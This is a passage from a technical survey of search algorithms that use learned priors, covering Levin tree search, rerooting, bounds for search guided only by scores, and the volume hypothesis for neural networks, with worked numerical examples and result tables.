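Another commenter pointed out that explicit planning programs may score too low. Such a program consists of the goal, a general planning method and a number that sets the planning time. A short formula can specify an enormous number, so an almost ideal policy may be only slightly longer than its goal. Kosoy agreed and called the version without computing time a toy model. Her more realistic version adds the logarithm of the computing time and the amount of memory to the length, each multiplied by a weight. It counts the resources used to prepare a policy, which corresponds to training,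 separately from those used to run it.

Commenters also doubted that a high score can identify the goal. In Go, one could change the value of a strange position that good play never reaches from −1 to −1.01 without affecting the best strategy. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's goal is essentially unique, but she conceded that such changes refute the conjecture as stated. She thinks weaker versions may hold.

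Other researchers have asked how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, regardless of how hard that behaviour is to match. *Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Orseau and colleagues, estimates the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than "just a device". As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) explains, they give each possible goal a Solomonoff prior and assume that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. A system with a simple, easily achieved goal could have a high probability of being an agent by this test and still score low on Kosoy's measure.

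### Finding a policy and carrying it out

A policy can be much harder to find than to carry out, or the reverse. Opening a lock with a random code of 40 binary digits takes 40 key presses if one knows the code, but finding the code takes about 550 billion attempts on average. For sudoku, a program that tries every way of filling the grid is short and comparatively easy to find, but with 50 empty squares it may have to try 9^50 (about 5 × 10^47) combinations.

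A search has to run a policy to test it, so a policy's running time affects both how hard it is to find and how long it takes to use. The search happens only once, but the running time recurs with every use. Suppose that one policy has 20 bits and takes a million steps per trial, while another has 30 bits and takes 1,000. If both need the same number of trials, they are almost equally hard to find, but each later use of the first takes 1,000 times as many steps as a use of the second. The second is therefore the better one to search for if the policy will be used a billion times, though there is little reason to prefer either if it will be used only once.

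Hernández-Orallo warns against confusing the difficulty of a task with that of a single instance. Learning to divide is a task, and 1252/626 is an instance of it. This instance seems harder than 6/3 because the usual method takes more steps. But if either were the whole task, the easiest policy would be to print 2, and the two would be equally difficult. An instance therefore has a difficulty only in relation to a larger task. Hernández-Orallo measures it by taking the policies that are easiest to find for the whole task at each possible threshold. Among those that solve the instance reliably, the one that is easiest to find sets the instance's difficulty.

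In the task with dots, one dot against sixteen is an easy instance, because sampling ten points on each panel nearly always gives the right answer. Three large dots against four tiny ones can be hard, because the panel with three dots is darker, so sampling more points only makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

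## From 2018: searching with a learned prior

If training multiplies the probability of the program that solves a problem by a thousand, the search constant falls by the same factor. Adaptive Levin search and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver already used experience this way, but they could only adjust a small table of probabilities or store old programs. A neural network can learn from thousands of solved problems, and its probabilities can depend on the whole current situation.

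### Depth divided by probability

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) applied Levin's idea to puzzles in which every action has a predictable effect. Its method, Levin tree search, searches sequences of actions instead of programs. The sequences form a tree whose root is the starting position. To expand a node, the search checks whether its sequence solves the puzzle and, if not, adds a new node for each possible next action.

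A trained network supplies the prior by giving each next action a probability. A node n is a sequence of actions, and its probability π(n) is the product of the probabilities of those actions. The search always expands the available node with the lowest d(n)/π(n), where d(n) is the number of actions in the sequence. Orseau and colleagues call the network a policy, but here it serves as a prior, because the search also tries actions that the network rates as unlikely.

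Sorting by probability alone would not work. Suppose a first action with probability 1/2 leads into an endless corridor with only one way to go. Every node in the corridor has probability 1/2, so the search would follow it forever and never reach a solution with probability 1/4 elsewhere. Dividing depth by probability prevents this, much as Levin search stops an endless program from blocking the others.

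To prove a bound, let n\* be the solution with the lowest cost, and let c = d(n\*)/π(n\*). A further action never lowers a node's cost, since the depth rises and the probability cannot. The search therefore expands only nodes with a cost of at most c before it reaches n\*. These nodes form a tree. For each leaf m of this tree, d(m) ≤ c · π(m). No leaf is the beginning of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, as in the Kraft inequality. Every node except the root lies on the path to some leaf, and the path to m has d(m) such nodes. Therefore

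expansions ≤ 1 + Σ d(m) ≤ 1 + c · Σ π(m) ≤ 1 + d(n\*)/π(n\*).

Suppose a solution has 20 steps. If the network gives each correct action a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.12, and the search needs at most 165 expansions. At 0.5 per step, the probability is about one in a million and the bound is about 21 million expansions. Each step adds about 0.15 bits to the solution's description length in the first case and 1 bit in the second, for totals of about 3 and 20 bits.

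The bound has the same form as Levin's:

| | Levin search in phases | Levin tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Programs | Sequences of actions |
| Prior | 2^(−L) | π(n), from the network |
| Time for the solution alone | t steps, including the check | d(n) expansions |
| Bound | 4 · 2^L · t | 1 + d(n)/π(n) |

The factor 4 disappears because the depth and probability of every node are available before the tree search expands it. The search can therefore sort the nodes exactly, without phases, and it never repeats an expansion. But it has to keep all unexpanded nodes in memory. Each expansion also requires running the network, which the bound counts as a single step.

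Orseau and Lelis (2021) prove in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They consider a tree in which each first action leads into its own corridor. After any algorithm has searched for a while, there is a corridor where it has gone least far relative to the corridor's probability. Suppose it has reached depth d in that corridor, which has probability π. If the solution lies just beyond that point, the algorithm has already used at least d/π expansions without finding it.

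A sequence of actions cannot contain a loop, however, so long solutions require a very reliable network. For a solution of 1,000 steps, the bound is about 2,700 expansions if the network gives each correct action a probability of 0.999, about 23 million at 0.99, and more than 10^48 at 0.9. In the maze with 952 squares, a four-line program described a path of 127 steps. In a tree search, the network would have to detect the regularity and predict nearly every step.

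A tree search can save work when different sequences lead to the same position. If the network's probabilities depend only on the position, the search can discard a node whenever it has already reached the same position with at least as high a probability. For example, if one of two actions always leads back to the start, only about 2d nodes remain down to depth d, instead of 2^d. A search through programs cannot generally do this, because no test can determine whether any two programs will always behave alike.

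### Drawing sequences at random

One can also draw sequences from the network and start again after each failure. If the solutions of at most d actions have a total probability of P, random attempts of this length need at most d/P expansions on average. The right length is usually unknown, so Orseau and colleagues also tested a method called LubyTS, which varies the length in the fixed order 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on. This gives the same mix of lengths as the random time limits described earlier. Its expected number of expansions is at most

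d + (d/P) · (log₂(d/P) + 6.1)

for every d.

Which method is better depends on how many solutions there are. In a tree with two equally likely actions at every node and a single solution at depth 20, Levin tree search needs at most about 2 million expansions. Random attempts of 20 actions need about 21 million expansions in total on average, since they repeat the same early steps, and the bound for LubyTS is about 640 million. If half of all the nodes at depth 20 are solutions, Levin tree search still has to expand about a million nodes to reach that depth, while LubyTS needs fewer than 480 expansions on average because it benefits from the total probability of all the solutions.

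Orseau and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them.

| Method | Levels solved | Expansions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search, all actions equally likely, up to 100,000 expansions per level | 88 | 94 million |
| One random attempt of up to 200 actions | 669 | 94,000 |
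| 200 random attempts of up to 200 actions | 881 | 5.8 million |
| LubyTS, 512 attempts | 884 | 11.5 million |
| Levin tree search | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| LAMA, a planning program without a trained network | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

The network clearly helped, since the same search with equal probabilities solved only 88 levels. The comparison with LAMA is less clear. On 998 levels, Levin tree search needed 2.7 million expansions and LAMA 3.1 million, but the other two levels took Levin tree search almost 4 million more. The totals also exclude the network's training, which took 3.5 billion steps.

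### When the network is wrong

Those two levels illustrate the main risk of a learned prior. The network had learned only from the training levels that it could solve in a single random attempt, about 65 per cent of them, so it provided little guidance on the hardest levels.

A few bad predictions can make a trained network worse than none. If the network in the 20-step example gives 18 of the right actions a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.0001, the bound rises from 165 expansions to 13 billion. Without a network, with two equally likely actions at each step, the bound would be 21 million. If the network gives a necessary action a probability of exactly 0, the search may never find the solution.

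The remedy is to mix the network's probabilities with uniform ones, for example by averaging the two probabilities of each complete sequence. With equal weights, every sequence keeps at least half of the higher probability, so the bound is at most twice the bound for the better prior. In the example, it is at most about 42 million when the network is wrong and 330 when it is right. A user who trusts the network can give it a weight of 0.9. The bound is then at most about 1.1 times as high as with the network alone, and at most 10 times as high as with uniform probabilities.

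One can also mix the probabilities separately at each step. If uniform probabilities get a weight of 1 per cent, the bound in the example is about 180 when the network's predictions are right. With the two bad predictions, the bound is 5.6 million, which is lower than with either prior alone because the network still helps with the other 18 steps. In the Sokoban test, such a mixture reduced the total from 6.6 to 5.0 million expansions. It made the easy levels slightly slower and the hardest ones much faster.

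However, the slowdown from mixing at every step can grow with the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, mixing can multiply the search time by as much as 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the uniform share as the sequence gets longer. If the network's weight at step t is t/(t + 1), the factor after 1,000 steps is at most 1,001.

No uniform prior exists over programs, but the usual prior 2^(−L) can be mixed with the learned one instead. The mixture keeps Levin's guarantee up to a constant factor. This only ensures that the search is not much worse than it would be without training, and the untrained search may already be hopeless.

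### Training for short searches

The network in the 2018 test learned to collect rewards, which is not quite the same as learning to keep searches short. Orseau and Lelis instead trained their networks using the bound d/π. They started with an untrained network and tried every training puzzle with a limited number of expansions. They then trained the network on the solved puzzles and repeated the process, doubling the limit whenever a round produced no new solutions.

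The usual training method minimises the sum of −log π over the solutions, so doubling a solution's probability reduces the sum by the same amount whether that probability was 1/4 or one in a million. The bound gives far more weight to the unlikely solution, because doubling its probability saves far more expansions.

Policy-guided heuristic search also uses an estimate h of how many steps remain. Halfway through the 20-step example, the network has given the right sequence a probability of 0.9^10, or 0.35. Levin tree search assigns this node a cost of 10/0.35, or about 29. PHS\*, a more aggressive version of policy-guided heuristic search, assumes that the remaining ten steps will be about as likely as the first ten, so it uses 20/0.35², or about 165, which is the cost of the complete solution. A good estimate lets the search skip high-probability nodes that are far from a solution. PHS\*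 isn't guaranteed to match the bound of Levin tree search, but a more cautious version, with the cost (d + h)/π, has a bound at least as good if h never overestimates the distance.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, replaced the neural network with many small tables. Each table gives a probability for each action based on one detail, such as a few squares near the player or the last action. The model multiplies these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose there are four actions and three tables, each of which gives a different action a probability of 0.01 and the other three 0.33. In each table, three actions tie for most likely, but in the rescaled product the action that has 0.33 in every table has a probability of about 92 per cent.

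This model's advantage is that its training problem is convex, so if no small change improves a setting, that setting is the best one overall. Neural networks lack this guarantee. With suitable parameters, −log π is convex. The exponential of a convex function is convex, so 1/π is convex too, and so is the sum of d/π over all solutions. But the guarantee holds only for a given set of solutions, and other solutions to the same puzzles might have been easier to learn from.

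The table shows the average number of expansions per solved test puzzle. In The Witness, the player draws a path that separates squares of different colours. Weighted A\* is a standard search that uses the estimated distance but no prior over actions.

| Search | Sokoban | The Witness | 5 × 5 sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A\* | 3,729 | 18,345 | 1,990 |
| Levin tree search with a neural network | 2,640 | 520 | Solved fewer than 1% |
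| PHS\* with neural networks | 1,522 | 782 | 2,867 |
| Levin tree search with context models | 2,132 | 103 | 5,667 |

No method is best everywhere. The distance estimate matters most for sliding tiles, where the neural network alone failed, although the context models solved every test puzzle without a distance estimate. The context models are also much faster to evaluate, taking 0.12 seconds on average for a Sokoban level, compared with 19.5 seconds for the neural network. On Rubik's cube, they needed about 500 expansions, while the earlier system DeepCubeA needed about 600,000. But DeepCubeA was designed to find short solutions, and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, compared with 82 for the context models.

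### Restarting from promising nodes

Even a good network assigns a very low probability to a long solution, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Rerooting avoids much of this problem by starting new searches from nodes where the search seems to have made progress. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) introduced it in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*.

Their algorithm, √LTS, gives each node a weight and in effect starts a separate Levin tree search there, with a share of the time proportional to the weight. A node's cost is the lowest value, over all its ancestors, of the cost of reaching it from that ancestor divided by the ancestor's weight. One can divide the path to a solution into any parts that begin at nodes with positive weights. The number of expansions is then at most the largest value, over all the parts, of

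(total weight of all nodes expanded so far / weight of the node where the part begins) · (cost of the part).

Suppose a solution has 40 steps, each with a probability of 1/2, and the search can recognise a promising position after every ten steps. Plain Levin tree search may need about 2 trillion expansions, whereas searching each ten-step part takes only 2,047. If the search finds 50 promising nodes, counting the root, and gives them equal weights, it needs at most about 102,000 expansions, even though 46 of those nodes are misleading.

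Rerooting needs only a clue that a node may be promising, whereas Solomonoff's plan for training a machine in small steps requires intermediate problems with their own checks. A wrong clue takes up only a share of the search time. But if all clues have equal weight and the number of misleading ones is unlimited, the search may never reach the solution. Dividing each clue's weight by the number of clues found so far prevents this and limits the loss relative to plain Levin tree search to a logarithmic factor.

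Orseau and colleagues designed one Sokoban level to illustrate the method, using each box pushed onto a marked square as a clue. The bound for plain Levin tree search was about 196 million expansions, and √LTS solved the level in 1,853.

The method still lacked an automatic way to choose the weights. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tested three. The first groups positions into closely connected regions, such as rooms, and gives more weight to nodes in small regions, which the search has usually only just entered. The second gives more weight to nodes with a short estimated distance to the goal. The third adds the two weights.

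They compared these with a method from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), in which networks generate intermediate positions and use them to adjust the probabilities of actions. The test puzzles included BoulderDash, where the player collects diamonds to open an exit; CraftWorld, where the player makes objects from limited materials; and finding a route through several cities on a grid. The table gives the average number of expansions on the test puzzles.

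| Search | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Route through cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A\* | 481 | 1,888 | 1,201 | 180,381 |
| Levin tree search | 195,451 (solved 10 of 100) | 306,224 | 1,914 | 217 |
| PHS\* with subgoals | 360 | 1,413 | 1,631 | 46 |
| √LTS, regions | 131 | 8,803 | 2,579 | 84 |
| √LTS, distance | 92 | 2,515 | 2,627 | 55 |
| √LTS, combined | 93 | 1,348 | 1,736 | 56 |

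Rerooting made a very large difference in BoulderDash and CraftWorld, but some of that is probably due to differences in training. Each method trained its own networks on the puzzles it solved, and those that could not finish within the time limit did much worse in the test. In Sokoban, two of the three rerooting versions needed more expansions than plain Levin tree search. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban positions do not divide into clear regions.

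The subgoal method had trouble with irrelevant detail. When 30 per cent of the BoulderDash squares contained dirt, which doesn't affect the solution, it solved only 11 of the 10,000 training puzzles. The version of √LTS that uses distances solved 9,996, and 9,995 with 50 per cent dirt. The version that uses regions solved only 605 with 50 per cent dirt, so automatic clues can fail too.

### Language models as priors

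A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so it can serve as a prior over anything written as text, including programs and chains of reasoning. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language Model Queries* (2026) uses such a prior to guide Levin tree search. Each node is a sequence of "thoughts", or intermediate reasoning steps, and the model gives the probabilities of the next ones. The bound d/π holds for any tree, including this one, and is especially useful here because every query to a large model takes a lot of computation. But the guarantee covers only solutions that are in the tree. If the model generates five next steps and the right one is not among them, no order of search will find it.

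Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, study the general question of how much training can speed up such a search. They extend Levin's result from programs to systems that move from one state to the next at random, such as a language model writing out its reasoning. They define a measure of time for these systems, which they call proper time, because the average length of the reasoning is unsuitable. For example, a model that guesses immediately writes very little but may need a billion attempts.

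Their main theorem states that the largest possible speed-up from training data D on a task with solution h satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the information that the solution and the data share. Roughly, it is the number of bits that the data save in a description of h. Suppose that the shortest description of a solution has 100 bits, but only 60 for someone who has the data. The shared information is then 40 bits, and training can make the search about a trillion times faster. The remaining 60 bits still make it very long.

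Another theorem limits the speed-up by the complexity of the process that produced the data. If a program of K bits describes this process, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K, because the data and the solution share only the information that comes from their common source. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex, whereas the usual theory of learning favours simple explanations. Learning would not help if the data came from Solomonoff's prior itself, because an untrained universal search already uses that prior.

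They also derive how the speed-up grows with the amount of data. They assume that the information shared by two texts of n tokens (words or parts of words) grows like n^β, where β is between 0 and 1. For a solution that takes T tokens of reasoning, training on n tokens then gives

log(speed-up) = T^β − β · T/n^(1−β).

For example, if β is 0.5 and T is 10,000, the right-hand side is 95 for a million training tokens and 99.5 for 100 million. It can never exceed 100, so more data eventually adds very little on tasks of this length. Longer tasks have a higher limit. The formula depends on the assumption about shared information, which is a conjecture about human text.

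These theorems concern the best possible trained solver. Nobody can calculate the limit for a real model, because shared information, like Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable. The theorems also require a way to check answers for each task. Achille and Soatto warn that a model with such a check and enough computing time can find answers by brute force without learning anything useful. A test that counts only correct answers would not reveal this, so they recommend measuring success per unit of computing time.

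## From 2021: what other search strategies can and cannot gain

Besides starting with a learned prior, a search can improve as it runs if failed candidates provide information about the right one. How much it can gain this way depends on what the check returns.

Suppose that the check returns only "pass" or "fail", and that exactly one of 2^l equally likely l-bit programs is right. As with the 1,000 equally likely candidates discussed earlier, every order of testing that repeats no program takes (2^l + 1)/2 tests on average. Randomizing the order does not lower this average, since it only picks among these orders. For 20-bit programs, the average is about 524,000 tests.

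If every program has l bits and takes t steps to test, any search that gets only "pass" or "fail" from each test needs about half of 2^l · t steps on average. Levin search needs fewer than 4 · 2^l · t, so no such search can be more than about eight times as fast as Levin search in this case. A larger speedup requires knowledge about the problem or a test that gives partial credit.

### Searches that see only a score

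*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies search methods that learn about a candidate program only from its score. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Silva used the language model Claude to help develop and check the proofs. The task is to find a program that prints a given sequence, and a candidate's score is the number of terms it gets right. Each candidate has several fields, such as the operation to perform or the register (a memory cell) to read, and each field has d possible values.

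The search starts from a poor candidate, the baseline. A set of fields is coupled if two conditions hold:

- Changing only some of these fields, in any way, leaves the score exactly as it was.
- Changing all of them in the right way raises the score.

The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled set. For example, suppose a lock has four dials, all set to 0, and its code is 7294. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, all four dials must be changed to the right digits before the score rises, so κ is 4. If a display shows how many dials are right, correcting one dial raises the score, so κ is 1.

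Silva proves that in the worst case a search must score on the order of

(d − 1)^κ / m

candidates before it finds an improvement, where m is the number of ways of setting the coupled fields that improve the score. The base is d − 1 because every coupled field has to move away from its baseline value.

The proof uses an adversary, who decides where the improvements are only after seeing what the search tries. Let M = (d − 1)^κ be the number of settings that change every coupled field. The adversary returns the baseline score for each of these settings until only m are untried, and those m are the improvements. A search without random choices therefore needs M − m + 1 attempts. Against a search with random choices, the adversary can place the m improvements at random, so the search needs (M + 1)/(m + 1) attempts on average. For the lock, M is 9⁴ = 6,561 and m is 1, so the average is 3,281.

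M grows quickly for programs. In Silva's system, a field that selects one of eight registers contributes a factor of 7, and a field that selects one of 54 operations contributes a factor of 53. With five coupled fields, M is 16,807 if they all select registers and about 418 million if they all select operations.

The bound holds for the hardest score with a given coupling width, and some scores with the same width are easier. A small width also does not guarantee an easy search. Suppose the lock's display shows one point for every dial still at 0, and five points for the right code. The baseline scores 4 and every partial change lowers the score, so no set of dials is coupled under the definition above, and κ is 0. Yet a method that accepts only improvements would be stuck at 0000 unless it changed all four dials at once. Silva also gives a relaxed definition, which requires only that partial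 changes do not raise the score by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0, this lock has a width of 4.

### How the cost rises with coupling

Silva shows that real programs can be as hard as the bound allows. In one example, a program doubles a running number at each of k steps and then subtracts 0 or 1, depending on one field. After the last step, it prints the result and starts again from there.

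Suppose k is 4, the starting number is 10 and the fields are 1, 0, 1, 1. The running number becomes 19, 38, 75 and then 149, which the program prints. Any other choice of the four digits would make it print a different number. With a suitable starting number and arithmetic modulo a large prime, every wrong choice gets every term wrong and scores 0. The score then gives no more information than "pass" or "fail", and a search that uses only the score needs (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average.

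Reading the sequence makes the problem easy. Without any subtractions, the program would have printed 160, and 160 − 149 is 11, or 1011 in binary, whose digits are the four fields. For 40 fields, this method takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, while a search by score takes about 550 billion attempts.

In another version, the program starts each round from 1 and prints its running number after every κ steps, so the k fields fall into k/κ blocks. The score now shows how many blocks are right before the first mistake, and the coupling width is κ. Each failed attempt rules out one value for the first wrong block. If the block's value is random, on average (2^κ − 1)/2 wrong values come before the right one. Adding these failures over all blocks, plus the final success, gives the lowest possible average:

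1 + (k/κ) · (2^κ − 1)/2.

For 24 fields, the cost is as follows.

| Coupling width κ | Blocks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 |
| 4 | 6 | 46 |
| 8 | 3 | 383.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 24 | 1 | about 8.4 million |

In general, the average number of attempts rises from 1 + k/2 to (2^k + 1)/2 as κ goes from 1 to k. Only the frequency of feedback changes, while the number of fields, the registers and the operations stay the same. With k = 40 and feedback after every step, the average is 21 attempts instead of 550 billion. Silva points out that this score matches the "royal staircase", a model that van Nimwegen and Crutchfield used to study how evolution alternates between long stagnation and sudden progress.

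### A conservation law

A search can also reformulate a problem so that fewer fields are coupled. For example, one could replace the four dials of the lock with a single switch that sets them all to 7294. The search is then trivial, but building the switch requires knowing the code. More generally, according to Silva's conservation law, each bit of structure put into a search removes at most one bit of searching.

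In symbols, let K(R) be the length of the shortest description of the reformulation, K(s) the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, N its length, and "search" the number of candidates that must still be scored in the worst case. Then

K(R) + log₂(search) ≥ f · K(s) − O(log N),

where f = log₂(d − 1)/log₂ d and O(log N) stands for a term that grows no faster than log N. If K(s) is 100 bits and the reformulation takes 60, a search with 54 operations still has to score something like 2^39.5 candidates, or nearly 800 billion, apart from that term.

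The proof uses a counting argument. If a reformulation leaves a million candidates, then the reformulation and a 20-bit number together identify the right program. If no description of that program is shorter than 100 bits, the reformulation must take at least about 80 bits to describe.

Silva proves the law only under several conditions:

- The score records only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence.
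- Exactly one program in the search space generates the sequence, and describing it takes as many bits as picking one candidate out of that space.
- The reformulation has a description of polynomial length. It preserves the scores and the coupling structure, and exactly one candidate still improves the score.
- The rest of the program, such as its loops and choice of registers, takes only about log N bits to describe.

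These conditions are restrictive because they exclude any sequence that many programs generate, although having many acceptable programs can make a search far easier, as in the sensor example with 103 acceptable policies. It is an open question whether the law still holds when a problem is reformulated to have many more right answers. The law also depends heavily on the second condition, which rules out any shorter description of the answer from the start.

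If the search uses no reformulation, the law gives a lower bound of about 2^(f · K(s)) candidates. Levin's upper bound for the shortest program is a constant times 2^K(s) · t steps, where t is the program's running time. The two bounds get closer as the number of operations grows. The last column shows how far apart they are for a sequence of complexity 100 bits, ignoring the logarithmic term, the constant and t.

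| Number of operations d | f | Gap for a 100-bit sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.631 | about 130 billion times |
| 12 | 0.965 | about 11 times |
| 54 | 0.995 | about 1.4 times |

The running time is missing from the lower bound because it counts candidates, whereas Levin's bound counts steps.

Silva includes Levin search among the methods that receive only a score. This is correct if the search runs every program without an input and compares each output with the sequence. But in Levin's theorem, each program receives the problem as its input, so it can read the sequence and compute the generating program from it. In the example with doubling and subtracting, one fixed program can recover the fields for every k. If that program has L bits, this form of Levin search takes at most about 4 · 2^L times as long as the program itself. For large k, this is far less time than (2^k + 1)/2 attempts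 take. The conservation law therefore does not limit Levin search in its general form.

### Reading the answer from the data

Silva built a system that combines search by score with methods that use structure. It had ten minutes per sequence on one computer. It succeeded on a sequence only if the program was shorter than the terms the system had seen, and a weighted vote among the programs that fitted those terms predicted at least 20 further terms correctly.

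The system succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61 per cent. But many of the sequences were duplicates, and the successes cover only 606 of 2,095 distinct targets, or 29 per cent. As a control, Silva shuffled 201 sequences whose order mattered, and the system accepted none of them, so the successes are unlikely to be luck.

Among the simplest cellular automata, Rule 30 was the hardest one the system succeeded on. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. The centre column of Rule 30 looks random, but the system found a 74.5-bit program that generates it and predicted 125 unseen terms. Instead of testing all of the roughly 10^22 programs of that length, the system searched restricted families of programs. Rule 30 was one of the 14 targets that Silva used while developing the system, so this success was not an independent test.

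The experiments are weak evidence for the lower bound. Silva found a gap between the slowest successes and the searches that ran out of time, as we would expect if search time rises exponentially, but the system's internal deadlines also affect this gap. All recorded times lie between 10 and 600 seconds, a range of fewer than six doublings, while program lengths vary by 110 bits. Silva accepts that these times cannot show whether each additional bit doubles the search time.

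One of the system's methods works backwards from the program's output to decide which operation should feed which. It builds a limited number of candidates without looking at their scores, then tests them. Considering so few possibilities makes the method fast, but it also means that it misses many programs. If a million ways of connecting the operations each give a different output, and the method can build only 1,000 of them, it can find at most 0.1 per cent of those outputs. Silva proves a limit of this kind by counting.

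A better method might miss less, but probably no fast method finds everything. Most cryptographers believe that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Silva proves that if such functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all sequences in some family, even though each sequence in the family has a short, fast program.

Nobody has proved such a limit without an assumption. A proof would show that P is not equal to NP, since short and fast programs are easy to check and would also be easy to find if P equaled NP. Kolmogorov suggested studying this search. He thought tiling might be too general a problem for attacking the question and factoring too narrow. Levin still likes the suggestion.

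Levin also recalls that in the 1950s, Sergey Yablonsky believed he had shown that a certain problem required exhaustive search. Kolmogorov objected that the proof covered only a specific type of algorithm. He challenged mathematicians to prove even what everyone believed, that multiplication takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method. Silva specifies which methods the bound covers, but it too leaves open what other methods can do.

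### When partial credit helps

Hill-climbing changes a candidate slightly and keeps the change if the score improves. Suppose the target is a random text of 20 letters and the score counts the correct letters. Hill-climbing can then change one letter at a time and find the target in at most 500 changes, 25 for each letter, even though there are about 2 × 10^28 possible texts. If the check only confirms a complete match, hill-climbing has no advantage.

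Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates, vary the better ones and often combine parts of two. They too depend on a score that rewards incomplete solutions. Larger populations and random changes help them cross small regions where the score is flat or misleading, but these methods are still subject to Silva's bound.

Partial credit is especially useful when a task has separable parts. Suppose a delivery robot needs three 20-bit programs: one to find the address, one to open the gate and one to put down the parcel. If it gets a reward only for a complete delivery, it has to find all 60 bits at once, which takes around 10^18 attempts. If each part has its own reward, three searches of about a million attempts each are enough. Silva proves that any two coupled fields must interact, meaning that the effect on the score of changing one depends on the other. So if the score is a sum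 of separate contributions, the coupling width is at most 1.

A task can have separate parts that its score does not reveal. The robot's three programs may be independent, but with a single reward at the end, the robot gets nothing unless all three work. Someone who designs the rewards can remove this difficulty if they know what the parts are.

In theory, Levin search can benefit from partial credit too. Achille and Soatto note that a universal solver can receive a description of the objective along with the problem, so it need not search blindly. Hill-climbing is then one of the programs that Levin search runs. If the hill-climbing program is 200 bits long, Levin search takes at most about 2^202 times as long as running that program directly. This slowdown is within the theorem's bound, but in practice one should run the hill-climbing program directly.

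### Gradient descent and random guessing

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, changes all the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces its error fastest. It needs more than a score, because it uses calculus to work out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. This takes only a few times as long as running the network once, while estimating the same effects from scores would take about a million runs for a million weights. But if small changes to the weights do not affect the error at all, gradient descent gives no direction for improvement either.

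Guess and check is the neural-network counterpart of drawing programs from a prior. It draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats this until a network gets them all right. If a random network succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p guesses on average. If random networks labelled each example independently and at random, p would be about one in 4 billion for 32 examples with two possible labels, and one in 10^600 for 600 images in ten categories. Real networks' labels are less random than this, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, consider guess and check infeasible beyond small training sets.

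Gradient descent is therefore much faster. Researchers disagree about whether it also finds networks that make fewer mistakes on new examples. According to the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, most networks that fit the training data also work well on new data, so it hardly matters how one finds them.

Experiments seemed to contradict each other. Pakman and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein (2024) tried guess and check with up to 32 training examples and got worse networks than with gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a method from physics to estimate how common good networks are. In many cases, typical networks that fitted the data did at least as well as carefully trained ones.

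Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 ways to set them. To estimate how many of these settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. A correction makes the walk less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the size of the correction for each one shows how common it is.

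They did this for three kinds of network and two sets of images, handwritten digits and clothing, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. They then took the most common test accuracy among the networks that got every training image right and compared it with the result of gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits both earlier results, although 600 images is still a small training set.

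Random guessing can work well on new data because a network with a substantial error rate is unlikely to fit several hundred training examples by chance. Suppose a random network computes the right function with probability 2^(−20). Guess and check then tries about a million networks. If each wrong one has an error rate above 5 per cent, about 340 training examples are enough to keep the risk of accepting any of them below roughly 5 per cent. Each halving of that probability doubles the number of guesses but requires only about 14 more examples. Random guessing therefore runs out of computing time long before it runs out of data. Pakman and colleagues add that random networks are much more likely to compute simple functions, so the probability of guessing the right function can be fairly large if it is simple.

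The width and depth of the network also matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves this for matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices. Networks found by guess and check do worse on new data as they get wider and better as they get deeper. The paper also proves that guess and check is worse than gradient descent for wide networks.

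*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a related version of the hypothesis, in which the kind of network that training finds depends mostly, apart from error on the training data, on how much of the space of possible weights each kind takes up. If this is right, gradient descent behaves somewhat like a very fast way of drawing from a prior. Its main advantage over random search would be speed, and the prior built into the network would largely determine which of the networks that fit the data it finds.

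### The size of the search constant

The search constant depends on how compactly a machine encodes its programs. Suppose a language has nine instructions and uses four bits for each. Four bits can distinguish 16 instructions, so seven codes are never used. A perfect code would need only about 3.17 bits per instruction. Over 30 instructions, the extra 0.83 bits each add up to about 25 bits and make the search about 30 million times slower.

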